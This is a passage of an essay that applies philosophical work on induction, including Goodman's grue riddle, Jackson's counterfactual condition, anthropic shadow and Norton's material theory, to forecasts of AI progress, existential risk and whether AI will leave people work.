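A second organization, METR, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025, METR researchers reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend might have accelerated in 2024 (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan et al. 2025). Later models provide a test of that possibility. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At the old pace, a model released nine months later would have reached about 150 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached 320 minutes.

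The size of the acceleration is less certain than its existence. METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days with its original tasks and 89 days with its January 2026 set. The new tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55 percent and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent, probably because the difficulty of the tasks was distributed slightly differently. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. That is about a third of one doubling in a period that contained nearly eight, so the trend changes only a little. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at which models succeed 80 percent of the time. This is roughly comparable to METR's estimate, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports very similar trends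 at 50 and 80 percent. The institute's doubling time is longer than 89 days but still much shorter than seven months.

Even whether a trend is "accelerating" depends on the scale. A horizon that doubles every seven months rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same space, but its curve steepens on a linear scale of minutes. Someone could also stretch the scale after 2024 until the whole record looked straight. That would change the description of the trend but not the forecast of which tasks the next model will complete, and results from new models test only the forecast.

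New models arrive every few months, so forecasters can correct a poor prior about the pace of progress fairly quickly. But the record since 2024 also fits more than one trend. On each of the three measures that sped up, several curves that bend upward predicted almost as well as the pair of straight lines, and Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. These curves give nearly the same values for the models already tested but diverge further with each year ahead, so a forecast for 2030 again depends on the prior a forecaster gives each one.

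## Whether the evidence depends on how the cases were collected

Some philosophers think that statisticians already know how to avoid the mistake behind the riddle, so it needs no special theory of predicates, simplicity or priors. They hold that we may project a generalization only if the examined cases would have had the property even if nobody had examined them. A diner who has seen only red lobsters should not conclude that all lobsters are red, because the ones she saw turned red when cooks boiled them. They think grue fails for a similar reason.

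### Jackson's condition

The philosopher Frank Jackson proposed the best-known version in 1975. Suppose that all the examined cases share some feature, such as having been cooked, and the new cases lack it. If we know that the examined cases would not have had a certain property without that feature, they do not support predicting that the new cases have the property. For emeralds, the feature is having been examined before t. A green emerald examined before t would still have been green if it had not been examined by then, but it would not have been grue, because things not examined before t are grue only if they are blue. So we may project "green" but not "grue".

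Jackson's condition also rules out the grue-like predicate about work, with its cutoff of 2031, because the power loom would still have left people something to do if it had come into use after that date. The break hypothesis that people defend is harder to judge. Here the feature shared by all past technologies is that they cannot do all work, so we have to ask what the power loom would have done to employment if it could have. The condition would rule out projecting continuity if we knew that such a loom would have ended work, and projecting the break if we knew that it would not have. Nobody knows which is true, so the condition allows both projections. To choose between them, a forecaster has to settle the economic question that the two sides disagree about.

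Godfrey-Smith (2003), in *Goodman’s Problem and Scientific Methodology*, tied the condition to how scientists collect data. Experimenters check that no third factor produced the pattern in their sample and that measuring did not alter the sample. With grue, the examination is the third factor. Godfrey-Smith also held that a hidden dependence spoils an inference even if the scientist does not know about it.

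A strict version of this requirement is too demanding. Crows are black because their feathers contain melanin, which albino crows lack. The blackness of every crow in a sample therefore depends on a feature that some other crows don't have. If that spoiled the inference, a person who had seen a thousand black crows would not be justified in expecting the next one to be black.

Goodman's example of emeroses shows that it is not enough for the examined things to have the property independently of being examined. An emerose is an emerald that someone has examined or a rose that nobody has. All the examined emeroses are green, and they would have been green without the examination, but it would be absurd to conclude that the rest, which are roses, are green too. In 1980, Jackson and Robert Pargetter therefore also required that the examined things would still have belonged to the class if nobody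 had examined them. This blocks the inference, because an unexamined emerald is not an emerose. However, if "emerose" is redefined to cover all emeralds and every unexamined rose, each emerald stays in the class whether or not anyone examines it. The inference still fails because nobody could ever collect an emerose that is a rose, since a rose leaves the class as soon as someone examines it. A sound method of collecting cases must be able to include things from every part of the class.

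Taken literally, that requirement forbids any inference about the future, since nobody can examine a machine that does not exist yet. One reply is that inferences about the future always rely on background theories about why later cases should resemble earlier ones, as well as on the sample.

### The objection from symmetry

Adina Roskies and Christopher Dorst have objected that a speaker of grue can use Jackson's condition against "green". She can claim that an examined emerald would still have been grue, and therefore blue, if nobody had examined it. On her view, "green" is then the predicate that depends on examination.

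Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, replies that someone who makes this claim could mean two things. If she uses "would have" in its usual sense, she believes that a stone's color depends on whether somebody looks at it. That conflicts with physics and chemistry, which rest on far wider evidence than the color of emeralds, so we can reject it without assuming what we set out to prove. Alternatively, she may accept all of our physics but insist that a world in which the stone is blue is more like ours than one in which it is green. Then she is using "similar" and "would have" in her own sense. When t arrives, she will expect newly dug emeralds to be blue and will see that they are green.

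The reply works for emeralds because the background science is well established. Forecasters who disagree about what a power loom that could do every task would have done have no such science to appeal to.

### Evidence that rests on other evidence

Thorn and Schurz point out that any condition like Jackson's will miss some bad predicates. One example is a predicate that lists the 24 general-purpose technologies and ends with "or else destroys civilization". Jackson's condition misses it because the wheel, which is on the list, would have satisfied the predicate whether or not anyone had examined it.

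In *The Disjunctive Riddle and the Grue-Paradox*, Freitag offers a version that covers such lists. He considers how our beliefs depend on one another, whereas Jackson considered how the facts do. Suppose we have drawn 99 of the 100 balls in an urn and found that all 99 are plastic, and we know that the last one is wooden. A trickster argues that since the 99 balls are plastic, each of them is "plastic or blue", so the last ball is probably plastic or blue too. Since it is not plastic, she concludes that it must be blue. She could use the same argument to conclude that it is radioactive.

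Freitag argues that we believe the 99 balls are "plastic or blue" only because we believe they are plastic, and we already know that "plastic" does not extend to the last ball. Evidence that rests on a predicate we know we can't project can't support projection either. Likewise, we believe the examined emeralds are grue only because we believe they are green and in our sample, and "in our sample" never extends to things outside it. We know the emeralds are green by looking, so our belief that they are green doesn't depend on their being in the sample.

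Thorn and Schurz answer with the case of Tamara, who does not know the date but has a sensor that detects whether things are grue. She finds that all her emeralds are grue, then learns that the time is t, infers that she examined the stones before t, and concludes that they are green. Her belief that they are green now depends on her belief about when she examined them, but her belief that they are grue does not. Under Freitag's rule she should therefore project "grue", although she has as much reason as anyone to expect the next emerald to be green. Thorn and Schurz raise the same objection to Warren, who has since combined a condition like Jackson's with one like Freitag's.

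Freitag's rule agrees with entrenchment about work. We believe that the power loom fits the break hypothesis only because we believe that it left people work and that it could not do all work. The second belief obviously does not extend to a machine that can do all work, so the evidence for the break hypothesis is useless. The evidence for continuity is sound, because employment records show that the loom left people work, regardless of what it could do. But, like entrenchment, the rule would reject the break hypothesis however good the reasons for it were.

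### Random order

Independence can also supply some of the prior probability that simplicity could not. Neth's *Random Emeralds* assumes that, in the best case for induction, every order of examining the emeralds is equally likely, and learning which of them are green gives us no information about when we will examine them. It follows that all color sequences with the same numbers of green and blue emeralds are equally probable.

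The hypothesis that all emeralds are grue allows only one sequence, in which all the green stones come before all the blue ones. If we will examine ten stones and the hypothesis implies that the first five are green and the rest blue, its prior probability can be at most 1 in 252, because there are 252 ways to arrange five green and five blue stones. With fifty stones, the first five of them green, the limit is about 1 in 2.1 million. Stones that are all green can be arranged in only one way, so the argument puts no limit on the green hypothesis.

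If technologies arrived in random order, break hypotheses would face a similar limit. Suppose that exactly one of 25 general-purpose technologies ends work. The chance that it would come last, after 24 harmless ones, is 1 in 25. But people can build only what their existing tools and knowledge allow, and a machine that can do all work could hardly have arrived before machines that do some of it. Neth describes a similar situation with emeralds. If the green ones are lighter than the blue ones and tend to lie nearer the surface, miners will find them first, and it becomes hard to say what color to expect next. John Moreland argued more generally in *On projecting grue* (1976) that nobody can rule out "grue" in advance, and that whether we should project it depends on the ways in which the sample is random.

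### Survival as a selected observation

Anyone who checks whether humanity has survived every technology so far will find that it has, whatever the risks were, because otherwise nobody would be left to check. The record of work is not limited in this way.

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one mostly by luck, and he notes that they cannot put a drawn ball back. Any civilization that can still review its draws will find no black balls, even if the urn contains many.

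The evidence meets Jackson's condition despite this problem. Humanity would have survived the steam engine even if no historian had ever studied it, so its survival does not depend on the examination. The evidence fails the requirement about reach, because no historian could ever add a technology that ended humanity to the collection.

In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that this leads people to underestimate the risk of any catastrophe that could destroy all observers. They had asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars in mind, but their simplest model fits any hazard. Let P be the chance of a catastrophe in some period, and Q the chance that humanity survives one. A history with survivors either contains no catastrophe, which has probability 1 − P, or contains one that people survived, which has probability PQ. The chance that survivors find a catastrophe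 in their past is therefore

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ).

If a catastrophe has a 50 percent chance of happening and people survive one in ten, survivors would infer from their own history a chance of 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent. *Anthropic Shadow* defines an overconfidence parameter as the true chance divided by the inferred one, which here is 5.5. The parameter grows without limit as the chance of surviving the catastrophe approaches zero. The paper concludes that historical estimates deserve no confidence when the event would certainly have killed everyone.

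Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this leaves out half the evidence. Survivors know what their record contains, but they also know that they survived, which was more likely if catastrophes are rare. Suppose a geologist finds two supervolcanic eruptions in 22 periods, and that life has a one in ten chance of surviving each eruption. She compares two hypotheses about the chance of an eruption per period.

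| | Chance of eruption: 1 in 11 | Chance of eruption: 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 22 periods | 15% | 0.0002% |
| The record holds exactly two eruptions, given survival | 1.9% | 28% |
| Both | 0.28% | 0.00006% |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, two eruptions in 22 periods is what one would expect if the true chance were 1 in 2, so the record alone favors the higher rate. But survival would have been extremely unlikely at that rate. Together, the record and the fact of survival favor the lower rate by about 5,000 to 1, the same ratio by which two heads in 22 flips would favor a coin with a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a fair one. The observed frequency is therefore a fair guide to the true chance. The forum post *against anthropic shadow* reaches the same result with a planet whose sky is more likely to be blue when catastrophes are rarer. Its inhabitants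 can correct their record for the blue sky, but then they must also count the blue sky as evidence, and they reach the same conclusion as if they had ignored it.

Thomas traces the opposite view to a misleading analogy. A woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes learns little about the smaller fish in the pond. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish there, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact alone does not determine what her catch shows. Thomas also imagines a Martian whose existence does not depend on eruptions on Earth, and argues that she should draw the same conclusion from Earth's record as people on Earth.

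The reply is convincing but incomplete. Survival is evidence, and estimates such as the 3.8 percent chance of catastrophe from the next general-purpose technology need correcting for the order of the draws, though not for the shadow. Drawing 24 balls without a black one is good evidence about the rest of the urn only if the balls are mixed. They are not mixed if the most dangerous technologies require the most advanced science, because the black balls then lie near the bottom.

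Research on extinction reflects this limit. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used the length of human history to bound the risk from natural causes, and deliberately left out nuclear weapons and other man-made dangers. Humans have faced the same natural hazards for many thousands of years, whereas nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, conclude that anything able to cause human extinction must have been either very improbable in the past or entirely unprecedented. A long record of survival can bound the risk only from dangers that were present throughout it.

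### What survivors can record

Disasters short of extinction, near misses and decisions to hold back a technology all leave people alive to record them, and they provide more information than a count of the technologies humanity has survived.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, and the cause turned out to be sunlight reflecting off clouds. The world avoided nuclear war that night partly because of one man's judgment, so its survival gives much less reason for confidence about the next alarm than if the system had worked. Known near misses are also a biased sample, because governments hide them. The public learned about Petrov only in the 1990s.

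In a well-known case of restraint, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists in July 1974 to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. No known disaster followed, perhaps because the precautions prevented one or perhaps because the experiments were harmless anyway.

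If humanity survived its dangerous technologies because people handled them carefully, then all the past cases share that caution, just as all the diner's lobsters had been boiled. By Jackson's condition, the record would then support survival only for technologies that people handle with similar care. A forecaster who projects survival onto AI would have to add the premise that developers and governments will be as careful with it. If the past technologies were never very dangerous, the projection doesn't need that premise, but someone has to show that AI is no more dangerous than they were.

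### Histories that list the successes

Historians write mostly about inventions that succeeded, which creates a more ordinary selection effect. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because he would have found such people even if the diet were unhealthy. It would be good evidence if he had picked the ten at random in their youth and they had all reached 100.

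The 24 general-purpose technologies are like the centenarians because economists chose them for having transformed the economy. Passenger airships and supersonic airliners also once looked promising, but they are not on the list because they did not transform the economy. Suppose that 240 technologies looked equally promising when they were new and 24 of them went on to transform the economy. A promising newcomer would then have a 10 percent chance of doing the same, but a forecaster who reads only the list will find that every entry did. A forecast based on the list therefore overstates how likely AI is to transform the economy, and how much. The overstatement is smaller for people who already have good evidence that AI will come into general use, since they can properly compare it with other technologies that did.

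The bias affects the four regularities differently:

- **Speed of spread:** A list of successes makes technologies look faster than they are, because it omits those that never spread. Electricity took decades, and it was one of the winners.
- **Rate of improvement:** Steady falls in cost look more common than they are. Companies tend to abandon products that stay expensive, and few people collect decades of prices for an abandoned product.
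- **Work:** The omission makes little difference. A machine that nobody bought took nobody's job, so adding the failures would lengthen the record without testing it.
- **Survival:** The failures were mostly harmless, and adding them would lower the estimated risk per technology. On the other hand, a history of successes also tends to skip products that people gave up because of the harm they did, such as asbestos insulation, which makes the survivors on the list look safer than technologies in general.

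Thomas's second version of the diet study suggests a remedy, which is to choose the technologies while they are young. A forecaster could take an old list of promising inventions, written before anyone knew how they would turn out, and check what became of each one.

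## The uniformity of nature and the facts behind a regularity

Even a fair sample of past technologies contains no future AI systems, so a forecaster needs a reason to carry a pattern from the sample to the new case. The traditional reason is the uniformity of nature, the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill treated it as an axiom behind every induction. The alternative is to look for the particular facts that produced a pattern and ask whether they also hold for AI.

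### The dilemma for a general principle

As the grue emeralds showed, the principle that nature is uniform is empty if it means only that new cases will resemble old ones in some respect. For example, if five technologies in turn leave people work, work, work, no work, work, the whole run fits the rule "the fourth technology leaves people no work and every other one leaves them some." Anyone can write a similar rule for any other run, so the broad principle is true whatever happens, and a forecaster cannot use it to rule anything out.

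Specifying the respects in which nature is uniform gives the uniformity principle content, but the resulting principle is often false. "Labor-saving machines increase employment in their own trade" was true of American cotton weaving for much of the nineteenth century, because cheaper cloth sold so much better that the mills hired more weavers. It was false of American farming in the twentieth century. Even in chemistry, the rule that a pure element melts at one temperature holds only generally. *A Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2003) points out that sulfur comes in several forms with different melting points.

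In 1948 Bertrand Russell tried replacing the general principle with five more specific postulates, one of which ruled out action at a distance. Norton objects that if all induction depended on this postulate, nobody could learn anything by induction in a universe with action at a distance, which is hard to believe. Saying that nature is uniform "in the relevant respects" doesn't help either. To specify those respects, we have to cite facts about particular subjects, and the principle is then no longer general. Otherwise "relevant" just means "the ones for which induction works", which is circular.

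### Whether technology makes the world less predictable

Ćirković and Walker (2021), in *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be*, argue that the principle is probably false of the future. Hume thought that we have no reason to believe that nature will stay uniform, and no reason to disbelieve it either. They think we do have a reason to disbelieve it, and they offer two premises:

- **Technology:** as technology advances, intentional action affects, or could affect, more of the universe.
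- **Control:** the parts of the universe that intelligent behavior affects, or could affect, are less predictable than the rest.

They conclude that people will become worse at predicting the course of the universe.

Ćirković and Walker's main example is Halley's comet. In 1945 astronomers could forecast that it would make its closest approach to the sun in February 1986, and it did. Its next approach is forecast for 28 July 2061. In 2020 that date was also 41 years away, and astronomers had better instruments and theories than in 1945. Ćirković and Walker are nevertheless less confident in the later forecast, because by 2061 more governments, and some private companies, will be able to push a comet off course. They imagine a Society for Thwarting Astronomical Predictions that does it with a rocket and a bomb.

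They do not expect the world to become completely random. Suppose a dealer goes through a deck repeatedly, turning over one card at a time. If the dealer never shuffles, the three of hearts comes up every 52 cards. If the dealer shuffles after each pass, an observer can still rule out the cards already seen in that pass. If the dealer puts each card back and reshuffles before turning over the next, the observer knows only the odds. On their view, the universe is moving from the unshuffled deck toward the constantly shuffled one.

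The technology premise is hard to dispute, especially since it covers unintended effects such as global warming. Climate forecasts show how much uncertainty human choices can add. Researchers combine physical models with scenarios of how societies might develop, and the forecasts differ more between scenarios than between physical models.

The control premise is much weaker, because people often control things to make them predictable. A thermostat keeps the temperature in a room steadier than the temperature outside, and the operators of an electricity grid hold its frequency almost constant. Ćirković and Walker concede that most of physicists' predictions concern apparatus designed to keep out confounding influences. Control could also keep a comet's path predictable. A government able to move comets could undo someone else's interference, and would have a strong motive to do so if the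 new path led toward Earth.

People's control over something makes it more predictable when they want to keep it steady and can do so. Their control makes it less predictable when they compete with each other or when forecasters do not know what they want. Stock prices are hard to forecast partly because traders act on the forecasts they believe, whereas nobody profits from acting on a forecast of a thermostat-controlled temperature.

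The premise also covers everything that people *could* affect, but the mere possibility of interference often changes a forecast little. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will divert Halley's comet, a forecaster who was 99.9 percent sure of the date of its return should now be about 99.8 percent sure. Ćirković and Walker agree that the diversion is unlikely and claim only that its probability is rising.

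They add that people may create beings, possibly artificial ones, as far beyond them in intellect as people are beyond apes, and that people could hardly predict a world run by such beings. They are right that the details would be hard to predict. A chess player facing a much stronger program cannot predict its moves, since a player who could would be as strong as the program. But anyone can predict that the program will win, because they know its aim. How predictable the world would be under a superhuman AI therefore depends heavily on whether people know what it is trying to do.

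The argument also applies to those who expect AI to break with past patterns. A forecaster who extrapolates the recent pace of AI progress is projecting a trend that a few companies and governments could slow or speed up. The spread of AI through the economy may be easier to forecast, since it depends on the separate decisions of many firms, and unusual decisions tend to cancel out in large numbers.

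Ćirković and Walker consider the objection that their argument undermines itself because it is an induction about the future of induction. They answer that they predict only a general decline in accuracy, much as a forecaster could predict without contradiction that the weather will become harder to forecast. This is a fair answer, but the prediction is too vague to help anyone decide which of the four regularities about technology will fail.

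### Particular facts instead of a principle

Norton gives up the search for a general principle. He compares two inferences:

- Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

The inferences about the melting points of bismuth and wax have the same form, but chemists accept the one about bismuth after measuring a few samples and would not accept the one about wax. Mill thought that anyone who could explain such differences had solved the problem of induction. Norton explains this difference with facts about chemistry. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, but "wax" refers to various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which need not melt at the same temperature.

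Norton concludes that every good induction is justified by a fact about its own subject. The fact justifies the inference whether or not the person making it knows the fact, and it also determines how strong the inference is. He holds that no rule covers all subjects, and sums this up in the slogan "All induction is local." Boyd's account of kinds also appeals to causes, but Norton does not require the cases to form a kind. Any fact that connects the examined cases to the new one is enough.

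A forecaster who projects a regularity about technology onto AI therefore has to find the fact that explains it, check how well established that fact is, and check whether it is also true of AI. "Technology" resembles "wax" more than "bismuth", since it covers a great variety of things, and no fact about technologies in general guarantees that they all affect employment in the same way. More specific facts may still explain why machines have left people with work to do.

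### Grue and the autumn leaves

Norton later applied the theory to Goodman's riddle. Goodman's strongest point was that the two vocabularies are symmetric, since each can define the other. *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New* (Norton, 2006) argues that this symmetry does no harm, whether or not it extends to everything else we know.

We are ordinarily justified in inferring that the next emerald will be green because we know that gems of the same type generally have the same physical properties, including color. We know of no such constancy for grue.

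A skeptic can reply by rewriting the fact about gems in terms of grue, then the rest of chemistry, and finally all of science. Norton answers that the two descriptions may then no longer disagree about anything. Measurements of 1 inch and 2.54 centimeters, for example, don't conflict because they describe the same length.

To show how this could happen with color, Norton supposes that at midnight every length and every duration doubles and every mass halves. He leaves out gravity, which would reveal the change. An emerald that reflected green light at 550 terahertz now reflects infrared light at 275 terahertz. But all clocks run at half their former speed, so every instrument still reads 550 terahertz. "Emeralds stay green" and "emeralds become infrared" therefore lead to the same prediction for every possible measurement, and Norton regards them as two descriptions of one world. Anyone who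 insists that they differ has to accept that science cannot express the difference.

This reply works only against a skeptic who rewrites everything. Someone might instead suppose that the laws of nature will really change in 2031 and that emeralds will then look blue to everyone. Norton treats that as Hume's older problem of choosing between different continuations of a pattern, and he relies on what scientists know about emeralds to address it.

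Facts have to settle the dispute about work. Whatever words a forecaster uses, people will either have jobs or not after a machine that can do all work arrives.

A forecaster who relies on facts can accept a predicted change when there is a reason for it. Briggs (2015), in *The Problem of Grue Isn't*, gives the example of autumn leaves. Suppose a leaf is "gred" if someone examines it before the middle of October and it is green, or if nobody examines it until later and it is red. In September, every leaf in a maple wood is both green and gred. "Gred" has the same structure as "grue", but a botanist rightly projects it because she knows that the leaves lose their green pigment as the days shorten. We reject grue because nobody knows of anything that would turn emeralds blue on a particular date.

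The example is slightly too easy, since the botanist has also seen many past autumns, and nobody has seen a machine that can do all work. But a known mechanism can be enough to support a prediction without a precedent. Suppose the water in a new reservoir rises a meter a year and now stands three meters below the top of the dam. An engineer can predict that the reservoir will overflow in about three years if nobody opens the gates, and the fact that it has never overflowed does not count against her prediction. Forecasters who expect AI to end work need a comparable measurement of how many tasks machines still cannot do and how fast that number is falling.

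### Why there has always been more work

The record is fairly strong. The economist David Autor and his co-authors Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller compared the job titles that the United States census recognized in successive decades, and estimated that about 60 percent of workers in 2018 held jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. They also matched patents to occupations, and found that new kinds of work tended to appear where inventions added to what workers could produce rather than where inventions took over workers' tasks. Before 1980 much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs, and afterward it shifted toward well-paid professions and, to a lesser degree, poorly paid services. So the regularity concerns the existence of work, and we can infer little from it about how well that work will pay or who will get it.

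Two facts explain most of this regularity. Each past machine took over some tasks and left others to people, and human labor was scarce, so employers bid for the workers the machines had displaced.

Suppose a chair takes an hour of cutting and an hour of finishing, so a worker makes four chairs in an eight-hour day. A machine then takes over the cutting at almost no cost. The worker can now finish eight chairs a day. If customers will buy the extra chairs at about the old price, an hour of the worker's time is worth twice as much as before, and the worker is better off even though half of the job has disappeared. Then someone builds a machine that finishes a chair for $2. No employer will pay a worker more than that to finish a chair, so a worker who finishes eight a day can earn at most $16.

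The employer always pays for whatever machines cannot supply more cheaply. This behavior raised wages when the cutting machine arrived, but it lowers them when machines can do the remaining tasks too. Anyone who relies on it to project the past pattern onto ordinary machines must therefore expect a different result when no task remains for the worker, unless scarcity protects the worker.

Suppose that in an hour one robot can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals, while a person can write one report or cook five meals. The robot is better at both, but it gives up 100 reports for every hour it spends cooking, so it makes sense to leave the cooking to people as long as there are few robots and plenty of demand for reports. If manufacturers can add robots until an hour of robot time costs $1, ten meals cost $1 to cook. People could still find work, but a person who cooks five meals an hour could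 earn no more than 50 cents an hour, which is not enough to live on.

### The horse

In the nineteenth century, railways took over long-distance haulage from horses, but demand for horses grew because passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations. Gregory Clark reports in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the number of working horses in Britain peaked in 1901, at about 3.25 million. An observer that year could have said that machines had always left work for horses, but the number then fell.

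By 1924 Britain had fewer than 2 million working horses. American farms had about 21 million horses and mules in 1900. That number rose to about 26 million around 1915, then fell to about 3 million by 1960. Clark points out that there was always a wage at which horses could have kept their jobs, but it would not have paid for their feed.

The observer was wrong to project the record without asking what explained it. Horses had remained in use because no engine was small and handy enough to pull a cab or a plough economically. Before the number of horses fell, early cars and tractors were already evidence that this was about to change.

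People differ from horses in ways that give reasons to expect a slower or milder result. A horse supplies mainly muscle, so one good engine could replace most of what it did, while people do thousands of different things. People also own the machines, vote, and can draw an income from savings or the state, so a fall in demand for their labor would not reduce their numbers as it did with horses, whose owners stopped breeding them. And some customers prefer a person even when a machine could do the job. The United States again has several million horses, mostly for riding, racing and company, which a tractor can't provide. But only customers' preference for a person would keep people at work if machines could do everything else for less than a living wage, and nobody knows how many jobs it could support.

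### What economic models imply

Economists have modeled the case in which AI can do every task. They agree about employers, and their conclusions differ mainly because they assume different things about the tasks and about how much computing power or other capital will be available.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh ordered tasks by complexity and assumed that machines take them over from the simplest upward. If task complexity has no upper limit and enough tasks are very complex, there is always work for people and wages may rise forever. Suppose that each time the complexity machines can handle doubles, they take over a quarter of the remaining tasks. After ten doublings, people would still do about 6 percent of all tasks, and the share would never reach zero. If there is an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also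 fall earlier if automation outpaces capital accumulation, because workers then crowd into the shrinking set of remaining tasks.

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo assumed that computers can do all economically valuable work and asked what happens as computing power grows. He distinguished bottleneck work, which is necessary for economic growth, from accessory work, which is not. In his model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the accessory work. Wages approach the cost of the computing power that could do the same job, and labor's share of total income approaches zero. The generalization "technologies leave people work to do" could therefore remain true in his model even after work was no longer people's main source of income.

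Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, emphasize weak links, which are tasks that hold back the whole economy because other tasks cannot easily take their place. They expect automation to speed up growth, but slowly, because output depends on the tasks that people still do. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and the tasks left to people took 5 percent of all working time before automation, then even machines that did everything else instantly could raise output only twentyfold, with everyone working on the remaining tasks. Those tasks would then be extremely valuable, but weak links protect workers only while people do them.

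None of these models shows whether the supply of human tasks will run out. Korinek and Suh modeled both possibilities, and Restrepo assumed that computers could do everything. Jones and Tonetti based their model on the history of automation, so their forecast is partly a projection from the same record. The models help by replacing a vague disagreement about whether AI resembles past technologies with narrower ones about whether there will be any necessary task that machines cannot do and how cheap the machines will become.

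These are better questions than whether the predicates in the two hypotheses are familiar or simple. They also distinguish the break hypothesis from its arbitrary copy with a 2031 cutoff, because none of the models depends on a date.

### Young workers since 2022

If AI were starting to use up the tasks left to people, the effect might appear first among beginners, who tend to get the routine parts of a job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported payroll data on millions of American workers through June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed occupations. It had fallen about 11 percent in the exposed occupations and risen about 10 percent in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10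 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the gap for young workers had widened steadily since the first version of the paper a year earlier.

Other economists soon proposed different causes. Google economists blamed interest rates, as Fortune (2026) reported. The most developed alternative is remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that it is premature to blame AI, because the occupations most exposed to AI are also the easiest to do from home. They used data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. According to the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*, they found that the fall in beginners' share of new hires is more closely linked to remote and hybrid work than to AI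 adoption.

The timing supports remote work as an explanation. The relative fall in junior hiring began in early 2022, according to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, and junior workers' share of new hires was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The explanation is also plausible because managers find it harder to train new employees at a distance. On this basis, *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), published in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, attributes 64 percent of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work.

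The timing argument does not rule out AI as a contributing cause, because ChatGPT could have worsened a decline that began before its release. The gap in the payroll data kept widening into 2026, and the shift to remote work that began with the pandemic explains this only if the effects of remote work are still growing. The studies also measure different things, and unemployment among graduates, beginners' share of new hires, and employment in exposed occupations could each have a different main cause. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. These findings fit both explanations.

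To separate the causes, economists can compare jobs that are exposed to only one of them. AI can do part of a hotel receptionist's work, but the receptionist has to be at the desk. If hiring of young receptionists fell as much as hiring of young programmers, remote work could not be the only cause.

What one should project depends on the cause of the gap. If AI caused it, the same thing may happen to experienced workers as AI systems learn to do more of their tasks, and calling workers back to the office would not help the young. If remote work caused it, the gap should shrink where firms bring people back, and the gap is not evidence about AI's effect on older workers. Both explanations fit the fall in young people's employment so far, just as green and grue both fit the emeralds observed so far. But unlike a clause about 2031, each explanation rests on a mechanism that economists can investigate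 now.

### How the facts themselves are known

A fact can license an induction only if it is true, and people learned by induction that elements have fixed melting points and that employers prefer the cheaper of two equal substitutes. Norton's critics conclude that he has only moved the problem of induction. Tom Kelly asks us to imagine the moment before anyone had inductive knowledge, when people would have had only particular observations and no general fact to license their first induction. Schurz and Thorn object that each licensing fact needs a more general one to support it, so the series has no satisfactory end.

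In his later book *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton replies that investigators can begin with a hypothesis, use it provisionally, and look for independent support afterward. If they find none, they must give up whatever they inferred from it. He denies that the supporting facts must become ever more general. In a mature science they support one another in many directions. By the 1860s, for example, physicists had evidence for the conservation of energy from falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and electric batteries, and the evidence from each field strengthened the case in the others.

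That support is circular, but unlike a crystal ball's support for itself, it could have failed. The philosopher Wesley Salmon imagined a psychic who gazes into his ball to find out whether crystal gazing is reliable and receives the answer that it is. Any method could pass such a test. The conservation of energy could have failed its tests at many points, because measurements of an engine or a battery could have contradicted the principle.

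The material theory of induction has other problems. Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, discusses a challenge from the philosopher Richard Dawid, a case in which an induction seems reasonable although no local fact supports it. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) objects that the main disputes about induction concern what standards and aims it should have, which no fact about the subject can settle. Similarly, a regulator who wants to avoid the worst outcome and an investor who wants to be right on average may accept the same facts about automation and still disagree about which AI forecast to act on.

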